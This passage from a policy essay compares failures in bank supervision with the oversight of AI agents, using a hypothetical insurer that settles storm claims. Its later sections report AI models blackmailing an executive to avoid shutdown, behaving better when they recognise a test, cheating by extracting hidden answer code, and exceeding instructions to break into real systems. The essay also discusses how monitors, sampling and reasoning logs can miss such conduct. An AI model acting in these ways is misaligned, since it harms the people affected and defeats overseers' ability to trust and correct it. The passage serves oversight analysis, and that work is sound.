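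A similar delay would be worse for the insurer. If examiners discovered the unapproved bank-details tool in June and took seven months to agree on a response, the September hurricane would hit before they acted, and the agents might handle thousands of claims in a night. The Fed's reviewers say supervisors could have imposed compensating controls, which temporarily restrict a bank while it fixes the underlying problem. The insurer's examiners could similarly have the tool switched off and the $5,000 payment limit restored on the same day, then discuss the permanent fix. Such restrictions are much easier to undo than a forced sale of bonds, so examiners should need less evidence to impose them.

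They would still do harm, because some storm victims would wait longer for their money. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu, the former acting comptroller, counts false alarms as ineffective supervision, along with missed dangers and late responses. Hsu also sees some of the slowness as a side effect of earlier reforms. Before 2008, teams assigned to different banks worked independently and applied different standards. Agencies such as the Fed then set up committees and standard procedures, which made the teams more consistent but slower.

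### Looking at one firm at a time

A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the 2008 crisis, concluded in 2011 that officials had believed risk was spread widely across the financial system when it was concentrated. Tarullo gives the example of mortgage securities that banks held before the crisis. These had top credit ratings and guarantees from specialist insurers, and capital rules treated them as very safe. Some of these insurers did little other business, and they could not pay what they had promised when the housing market collapsed. An examiner at any one bank would have seen a guaranteed investment, because seeing the danger required adding up what the same few insurers had promised to everyone.

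The SEC's programme had a similar gap. Its stated aims included protecting the wider financial system, but the inspector general noted that none of the programme's criteria for success directly concerned a firm's failure or the damage a failure would do.

By 2022 the Fed had analysts who studied the whole industry. That June they listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised bond losses relative to capital, and on 14 February 2023 they used it as an example in a briefing to the Fed's Board of Governors. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* says it is unclear how this work influenced the supervision of individual banks. The analysts had not considered what would happen if uninsured depositors ran from many banks at once. SVB's collapse set off that kind of run, and regulators closed Signature Bank within days and First Republic several weeks later.

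For the insurer, the developer of the underlying model is in the position of those specialist insurers. Suppose the March update makes the agents at ten insurers overpay by 2%. A reviewer comparing all ten would see that the errors began on the same day and would suspect a failure in the shared model rather than ten small, separate faults. The reviewer also needs the authority to make every insurer restore the earlier version, or the warning could have as little effect as the February briefing.

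### What supervision is for

Politicians, bankers and the agencies themselves all blamed supervisors for the failures of 2023. Tarullo thinks they agreed so readily partly because nobody has defined a supervisor's job. Congress tells supervisors to keep banks safe and sound but has never said how safe. Removing all risk would stop banks from lending, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

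In the 1960s supervisors made that decision one bank at a time, because there were few detailed rules. Today capital and liquidity rules largely determine it. Tarullo argues that when a bank already complies, supervisors should protect the level of safety that the rules were meant to achieve. For example, one early international rule required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend only if it lasted more than a year, so banks made many promises that lasted just under a year. They obeyed the rule while taking more risk than its writers had expected, and only someone with access to a bank's records could easily see this. Tarullo argues that the same principle also limits supervisors, who should not quietly raise a requirement that the rules have already set.

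Tarullo doubts that the agencies can do this job reliably. In good times, hardly anyone outside the agencies wants less lending. When the agencies proposed guidance on risky commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after large losses on such loans. Tarullo also argues that when senior officials standardise examiners' work to monitor it, they discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful. He suggests that AI tools for supervisors may eventually be the best way around these problems.

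The inquiries give some support to another view, that the rules themselves matter most. Tarullo says there was a fair degree of consensus that outdated and inadequate rules, along with the banks' own poor risk management, were mainly to blame for the 2008 crisis. Bear Stearns's compliance with its requirements fits that view. Weaker rules mattered in 2023 as well. Under the liquidity rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the safe, easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. Such a breach would have required the bank to act without anyone having to win an argument about its rating. But rules cover only the dangers their writers foresaw, and the SEC's liquidity requirement did not cover the loss of secured lending.

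AI agents have few detailed rules of this kind, so their supervisors would start roughly where bank supervisors were in the 1960s. Someone would have to decide how many wrong payments are acceptable in return for faster claims. If examiners decided this case by case, two insurers with the same error rate might get different answers. Setting the tolerance publicly beforehand would be fairer. It would also be easier than in banking, because an examiner can count wrong payments in a sample of claims but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Rare, severe failures would still require judgement.

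### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The Fed has since moved towards narrower supervision. In November 2025 it released operating principles that put material financial risks ahead of procedures, much like the OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule. That month it also changed its ratings for large bank holding companies. To count as well managed, a company previously needed satisfactory ratings in all three categories (capital, liquidity, and governance and controls). It can now qualify with one mildly deficient rating. The Fed argued that under the old test a financially strong company could be labelled badly managed because of a single weakness. Barr, still a member of the Board, opposed the change. SVB's parent company would have passed the new test in August 2022, although the bank would have had a poor CAMELS rating.

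The Fed is also cutting its supervision staff, by 30% according to an October 2025 report that Tarullo cites. Between 2016 and 2022, that staff had shrunk by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

The case for narrower supervision predates these changes. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, compared examinations to management consulting and argued that examiners should focus on the kinds of core risks that brought down SVB. SVB's list of open findings gives his argument some support. Of the 31 findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Tarullo likewise observes that supervisors concentrated on how SVB managed its liquidity and paid too little attention to how much it had.

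But the six liquidity findings were about procedures too, and they identified real weaknesses 16 months before the run, when SVB's profits and reported capital still looked strong. Examiners who had to show material financial harm would have found it hard to issue those findings that early. The Fed's staff also blamed a higher standard of proof for some of the delay at SVB, and the new approach is likely to raise that standard again. SVB's failure is a good reason to have examiners look at interest rates and deposits first, but not to make them wait for stronger evidence before they act.

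In a capital proposal published in March 2026, the three agencies also plan to tighten one of the rules that hid SVB's condition. Like most banks, SVB did not have to subtract unrealised losses on its bonds from its regulatory capital. It reported equity of about $15 billion at the end of 2022, but this would have been roughly minus $3 billion if all its bonds had been valued at market prices. The proposal would make more banks count such losses, although Tarullo considers it much more favourable to banks overall than the abandoned 2023 version.

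## Evidence that supervisors come to favour the firms they supervise

The supervisors of Bear Stearns and SVB knew about serious weaknesses and did too little about them. One possible reason is capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the firm it supervises. Bank supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because examiners can spend years in close contact with one firm, have wide discretion and work mostly in secret.

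Capture can work through money, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank that might later offer them a job, or an agency goes easy on a bank whose fees pay its staff. James Kwak, a law professor, described a less obvious kind in the book chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). He argued that regulators sincerely adopt the industry's outlook, even if nobody offers them anything, because they see bankers as people like themselves, respect their status and meet them often.

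An examiner who sincerely shares a bank's outlook is hard to tell apart from one who has made an honest error. In 2006, an examiner might have accepted a bank's view that house prices would not fall across the whole country. The bankers might have persuaded the examiner, or the examiner might have agreed because most economists thought the same. One useful check is whether someone with looser ties to the bank judges the bank more harshly.

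### Ratings and careers

American banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the two take turns examining the bank on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares the ratings that each gave to the same bank. Because the schedule was fixed, neither supervisor could choose the weaker banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to reverse some of the federal downgrades afterwards. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed.

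Honest errors by individual examiners would not all lean the same way, so the state agencies were clearly softer. But the researchers found no evidence that state examiners were hoping for bank jobs. The gap was related to how much weight each side gave local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. A state supervisor who spares a weak bank because the town needs its loans may be captured or just have a different view of the public interest.

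Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large set of published CVs to study job moves between regulators and banks in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, more regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is light. Instead, more regulators left when enforcement was intense. The researchers think banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when enforcement is strict. That gives regulators a different bad incentive, to make the rules complicated.

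These career data cover whole states and periods, so they could miss an examiner who did a favour for one bank. Studies of other agencies come closer to individual decisions, with mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that career ambitions were mostly associated with tougher enforcement, though lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. A patent examiner has a lot of control over a single application, but several people usually review a large bank's rating, which should make it harder for any one of them to trade a favourable rating for a job.

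### Washington Mutual and its supervisor's fees

Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 and remains the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the thrifts it oversaw. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue.

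Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008. In those years the OTS never took public enforcement action over the thrift's lending, and it kept the overall rating at 2 (satisfactory) until February 2008. The OTS director called the thrift his "largest constituent" in an email. The FDIC, whose insurance fund was exposed to any losses, pushed for a lower rating in 2008, but the OTS resisted and restricted the FDIC's access to loan files.

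The fees can't fully explain the thrift agency's passivity, because the SEC did not depend on fees from Bear Stearns and was just as passive. One of the thrift agency's examiners wrote that it was hard to justify more than nagging while Washington Mutual had not suffered real losses. The SEC's staff left Bear Stearns alone for a similar reason. Fees probably worsened a common reluctance to act before a firm has lost money.

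The fees also gave the thrift agency a reason to attract more banks. A bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, and Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved from the OCC to the thrift agency in 2007. After the agency closed in 2011, its thrifts got the stricter supervisors that Granja and Leuz studied. This change supports the view that the agency had been unusually lenient, but it does not show that fees were the reason.

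### What insiders reported

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not foreseen the financial crisis. The staff Beim interviewed described a fear of contradicting superiors, a habit of softening conclusions until everyone agreed, and deference to the banks. One said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. No bank could have arranged a job offer or learned much about a new examiner in that time, so the remark is better explained by examiners coming to share the banks' outlook than by financial incentives.

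Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. A senior supervisor called one Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the team did little to challenge it. Segarra's superiors also pressed her to change her conclusion that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied any favouritism and said it based personnel decisions on performance. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether the supervisors were too close to Goldman.

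The recordings are good evidence of how examiners talk when they think no outsider is listening, which ratings data cannot show. But they cover one team, and the public has heard only a small part of them. Superiors can also have good reasons to overrule examiners, such as evidence from other banks. Beim's account carries more weight because it draws on many people and the New York Fed commissioned it.

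The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed safeguards against capture at the Federal Reserve in 2017, the OCC in 2019 and the FDIC in 2020. Each agency had relevant policies, and the GAO recommended improvements at all three. Congress can use these audits to check whether examiners record their reasons and declare conflicts of interest, but not whether they would have been tougher on a bank they knew less well.

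### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Wills lists remedies that supervisors already use, including moving examiners to a different bank at least every five years, making them wait before they can work for a bank they supervised, running more horizontal examinations, giving several agencies overlapping responsibility, and bringing in outside reviewers.

In banking, the evidence is strongest for having more than one agency supervise the same firm, because Agarwal and colleagues could measure what a second supervisor changed. The Washington Mutual case shows that the second agency also needs its own access to the firm's files and the power to act on what it finds there.

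Putting more distance between supervisors and banks can also reduce favouritism. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found in *Supranational Supervision* that the ECB required banks to hold more capital against loans to the same companies than national supervisors did, and ended their favourable treatment of larger banks. But the banks' risk models became less informative, which suggests that the ECB lacked some of the national authorities' local knowledge.

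Rotation involves a similar trade-off. SVB's new supervisory team brought a fresh perspective but was slow to overrule its predecessors, and the Texas thrifts showed the danger of losing most supervisors at once. Replacing a third of a team each year would probably preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole team every five years, though this evidence is indirect because neither episode was designed to test rotation.

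The case for waiting periods is weaker. American law makes senior examiners wait one year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised, but the career studies do not measure the rule's effect, and a much longer wait would make it harder to recruit examiners. Horizontal examinations can reveal that an examiner has grown used to one bank's unusual practices. They help less when banks share a mistaken belief, as many did about house prices.

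Outside review has been tested in pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also dealt with auditors who had a financial motive to misreport, and a central pool would do much less about auditors who sincerely share a factory owner's views.

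### Why AI evaluators may be easier to capture

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which few public bodies can pay. The career studies suggest that the prospect of such a salary need not make examiners lenient, since a company may want to hire someone who has shown skill at finding faults. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so an AI examiner who angers one loses a larger share of possible future employers than a bank examiner would.

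Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), written by three former officials and technology policy specialists, describes access as granted at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. It adds that the people able to test these models well increasingly work in private companies. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may lose access to the next model. Careful contract terms can reduce this pressure, but the law guarantees bank examiners entry, so they do not face it. A legal right of access would therefore probably protect evaluators' independence better than a ban on changing jobs.

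Companies that only deploy agents have less of this leverage. If ten insurers use the same model to settle storm claims, an examiner who moves from one insurer to another keeps most of the relevant technical knowledge, and mainly has to learn who can raise a payment limit and how the claims department works. Rotating examiners should therefore sacrifice less expertise here than in banking. Specialists in that model would be harder to rotate, and they would deal with its developer year after year.

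Agents' logs also allow a better test for capture than bank supervisors have. The insurer's regular examiners and a second team that has never met the insurer's staff could each grade the same 200 claims from the logs. Random disagreement would suggest ordinary error. If the regular examiners were consistently more lenient, either they had become too sympathetic to the insurer or they knew something relevant that was missing from the logs. The two teams could review the disputed claims together to find out which.

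### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

In 2026 American debate turned to an industry-funded regulator for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the SEC. Thomas proposed an AI version in Lawfare, a legal publication, in April. Google published a similar plan in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed in July. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped to develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC. That proposal left open how to fund the body and what it would test.

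Thomas's July design is the most detailed, and much of it concerns capture. Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the body. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The body would have its own staff, paid at market rates, and separate groups would design the tests and enforce the rules. A government agency would approve the rules and the budget, and could itself write a rule or punish a company if the body failed to. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas's April article, responds to the objection that industry would capture such a body by arguing that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal public process would be an improvement.

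If five developers shared the cost of supervision equally, each would supply 20% of the supervisor's budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its supervisor. Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, and would set legal limits on the charge. Funding would still be concentrated, since a few cloud companies sell much of that computing power and Google is both a seller and a developer. But a company could not reduce its bill by switching to a gentler supervisor, and that probably matters more than the exact share it pays.

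Thomas's method for choosing independent board members is more worrying. A candidate would need majority support from both the sitting independent members and the industry members. On a board with seven independent and five industry members, three people from AI companies could block any critic. Thomas wants members whom the industry respects, but this rule seems an easy way to end up with members who share the industry's outlook. Companies would also lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. This keeps the committees' expertise current but has the same drawback.

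The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. The article proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what counts as safe.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, objects to relying on such a body. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts that self-regulation could have a narrow role but argues that it cannot replace public oversight, and he warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, argues the opposite in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026), predicting that direct government regulation would protect the leading companies from newcomers.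 Both dangers are real, because any threshold for membership determines who bears the costs and who gets a vote. For this reason, Thomas would let the government agency set the threshold.

An August article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, focuses more on the risk of a supervisor becoming too powerful than on the risk of it being lenient. It argues that a body able to keep a model off the market would need close government supervision to be constitutional, and would over time become a federal agency in all but name, as it says happened in the regulation of brokers. It recommends several smaller bodies, each covering one kind of risk under an existing agency. Competing evaluators could expose one another's mistakes, but they could also compete for customers by being lenient, as critics accused the thrift agency of doing. The article accepts that Congress would have to guard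 against this.

FINRA's history gives Steele some support. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that trading firms had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. The resulting order required strong representation from outside the industry. FINRA's board now has 12 seats for public members and 10 for industry members. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight and independent hearings would remain. That argument may be fair for brokers, but the request shows that an industry can ask to reverse a safeguard decades after the scandal that produced it.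 For AI supervision, Congress would therefore do better to write a public majority into law than leave it to the supervisory body's own rules.

The AI version remains a proposal. In early September the administration was still considering it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which supported the idea. Later that month President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Such a pact lacks the compulsory membership that Thomas considers essential, as did the SEC's programme for investment banks. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) urged Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

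Even if Congress adopted Thomas's design, the new body would examine the developer, not the insurer. It would check how developers monitor models after release, so it might catch the faulty March update but not the insurer's own changes.

### Political influence on the government's testing centre

The US Commerce Department already has a small office that tests advanced models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its case raises a worry other than capture by industry. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

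In November, ABC News published an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began to ask why.

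Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, so political control could also give the industry influence over the centre. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, because its $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and would pay for roughly ten engineers at Thomas's benchmark, with nothing left for computing. The investigation does not report that anyone changed a finding, and its evidence about the new reporting line comes from two unnamed people who have left government. The lack of publications is easier to verify than political interference. It is also harder to excuse, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's results with what developers say about their own models.

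This complicates Thomas's plan, which would turn part of the centre into the agency that supervises the new body. Thomas expects any such agency to follow the party in power, since presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and relies on the body's private board for independence. But the agency would still approve the board's budget and rules and could veto its members. A White House that wanted a favourable result could use any of these powers to pressure the board, and a board with strong industry members might not resist if the companies wanted it too. Congress could make this harder by requiring the centre to publish every test result by a fixed date, with only the dangerous technical details removed.

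## What firms conceal from supervisors and what records of agents reveal

Even an examiner with no ties to a firm depends on it for most of the facts. A bank knows more about its risks than its supervisor does, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Supervising a company that uses AI agents poses a second problem, because the company may not know what its own agents have done and so cannot report it.

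### Banks that understate their risk

Regulators usually rely on banks' own risk figures because large banks are too complex for outsiders to calculate the figures themselves, as Houben (2018) explains in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*. One such figure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects its trading to exceed on only one day in 100. Under the rules of the 2000s, a bank's capital requirement for trading rose in proportion to this figure, with a multiplier of at least three. An honest bank should have two or three days with a bigger loss, called violations, in a year of 250 trading days. Under those rules, five or more violations raised the multiplier.

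If a bank understates its value at risk by 20% and its trading results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight violations a year. Its multiplier will then rise from 3 to 3.75, which cancels the saving (0.8 × 3.75 = 3). But violations take months to build up, so a bank that is short of capital today still gains time by understating its risk.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares large banks' own risk estimates with their later trading losses. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported estimate substantially more often in the following quarter. The first draft, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2014), reported three times as many of these violations for a one-standard-deviation fall in capital. The pattern was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was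 under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

Models built by honest banks also fail more often in a crisis, because they were fitted to data from calmer times. Begley and colleagues address this by using a point in the Basel international capital standards where the gain from under-reporting changes abruptly. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) addresses it more directly by examining loans that several banks made jointly, so that each bank was estimating the risk of the same borrower at the same time. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A crisis cannot explain that difference, since every bank in the group faced the same one.

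*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper by Behn, Haselmann and Vig that was published in 2022, examines business loans in Germany. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to set the capital they held against a loan. They switched one portfolio at a time, so the paper could compare loans under the old and new methods within the same bank. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the new method defaulted more often than the others, yet banks held less capital against them.

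The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so their loan officers seem to have known about the risk that the models missed. An examiner can likewise compare the figures a firm reports with those it uses to run its business. If the insurer whose agents settle storm claims reports that 0.5% of payments are wrong but sets aside money to cover 2%, the examiner should ask it to explain the difference.

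### Lehman Brothers on reporting day

Lehman Brothers made itself look safer on the few days a year when outsiders saw its balance sheet. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the firm's collapse, described the method in a March 2010 report.

Investment banks often raise cash through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they sell bonds and promise to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash it received, and relied on this larger than usual margin to record the deals as sales. The bonds left the balance sheet, and Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. After the quarter ended, it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

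Lehman removed about $39 billion of assets in this way at the end of November 2007, $49 billion at the end of February 2008 and $50 billion at the end of May. In May it reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, which would have been 13.9 times without Repo 105. Valukas concluded that hiding the deals was misleading whether or not they met the letter of the accounting rule.

Staff from the SEC and the New York Fed had been working at Lehman since March 2008, but Valukas found no sign that Lehman had told them about the deals. Working on site was not enough, because they did not know what to ask for. Daily balance sheets would have shown assets falling at the end of each quarter and rising soon afterwards. Some insiders knew about the deals, and one of them, a senior accountant named Matthew Lee, told Lehman's auditor in June, three months before the collapse.

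### Models that recognise a test

An AI agent can produce a similar distortion without anyone at the firm intending it. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the model down and the company's emails contained material for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

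Those two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this by altering the models' written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking fell when the reasoning described the situation as a test and rose when it did not.

Newer models make test results even harder to interpret. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw it reason extensively about the test environment. The model also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of the tasks that the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate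 was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters to a supervisor because better training should carry over to real work, whereas good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

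METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. It might worry more about a future model that showed much less. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model scores well on tests of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to do well on those tests.

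The insurer's examiners should therefore give more weight to claims that the agents settled in ordinary business before anyone announced a visit. Staged test claims are still useful for situations that have not yet arisen, such as a hurricane.

### What the records leave out

A company can be slow to find out what its own agents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and had access. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to meet an outside request from METR.

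At the insurer, examiners could ask for five kinds of record.

| Record | What examiners can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which tools the agent used, when, and for what amounts | Why it acted, whether the customer was owed the money, and any use of a tool that keeps no log |
| Reasoning text | What the agent wrote while it worked on a claim | Influences on the decision that it did not write down |
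| Permissions | What the agent could do on a given date | What it actually did, and what it could do the day before |
| Human approvals | Who approved a payment, and when | Whether that person read the claim |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, in the firm's own account | Anything that nobody noticed or chose to report |

Of these records, reasoning text is the easiest to trust too much because it looks like an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Reasoning text is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. A line such as "this stain looks old, but I will pay" gives the examiner a good lead, but the agent may have misjudged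 a claim even when its reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

Supervisors need to check how quickly people approve actions, because an adjuster who approves 400 payments in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, but the record still shows 400 human decisions. They also need to compare the settings with the safeguards the firm says it has. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats went on for eleven months, and Anthropic disclosed them in its August risk report. Incident reports depend most on the firm's willingness to admit problems. Moody (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the news came out that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

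Each record is more useful when read alongside the others. After the September hurricane, the permissions would show that the claims agents could pay up to $50,000, the approvals might show that no one senior had agreed to that limit, and the action log would show how many payments had exceeded $5,000. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning text, but argues that reviewers should not accept such records without checking them.

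When examiners read a firm's records more closely, the firm also has a reason to record less. The supervisor would need to specify the minimum records the insurer must keep, and for how long, before the examinations begin.

### Looking for one harmful action in 100,000

An insurer's agents might take five million actions a year, far too many for people to read. If one in 100,000 is harmful, such as sending a payment to a stranger's account, that makes 50 harmful actions a year.

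If a share *p* of actions is harmful, an action picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. A random sample of *n* actions is entirely harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.00001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance is about 1%. A 95% chance requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ to fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*, which is about 300,000 actions. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

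By the same formula, an examiner who reads a sample of 1,000 actions and finds no harm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 are harmful. At this insurer, that would still allow up to about 15,000 harmful actions a year.

Samples of 1,000 actions are big enough to detect common problems, such as agents exceeding their limits in about 2% of actions in the proposed trial with 120 insurers. Pooling the samples would help detect rare problems. If all 120 insurers used the same model with the same fault, their combined quarterly sample of 120,000 actions would have a 70% chance of including at least one harmful case. This is a strong argument for horizontal examinations, although pooling would not help detect a mistake that only one insurer had made.

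Risk-based sampling checks more of the actions that are most likely to be harmful. Suppose 2% of the agents' actions involve large payments or changes to bank details, and this group contains 80% of the harmful actions. If one action in 2,500 within the group is harmful, a sample of 1,000 from it has a 33% chance of finding a case, and a sample of about 7,500 has a 95% chance. The method depends on the examiner judging correctly where harm is likely. SVB's supervisors looked least closely at the areas they had rated as safe, so part of every sample should remain random in case the examiner makes a similar mistake.

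Software can read every record. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If 50 of about 5 million actions were harmful, it would flag 45 of those and about 5,000 harmless ones. At about 30 seconds per flag, a person could check them all in about 42 hours. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, so the checker would have to stay alert through long runs of false alarms.

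The 90% figure is the weak point because it is hard to check. The five missed cases would be among almost five million unflagged actions, and finding even one by random search would take about three million readings. A better check is to plant harmful examples in the records and count how many the reviewer finds, though this covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agents, it may share their mistakes.

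This arithmetic holds only if the sample comes from a complete set of records. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The second search covered about 481 million. It first looked for signs of internet use, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but one of the company's own models judged the others, and nobody outside the company can easily repeat the search.

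### Evidence that the public does not see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much a judgement can depend on unpublished evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that it could not exclude harmful aims in the models.

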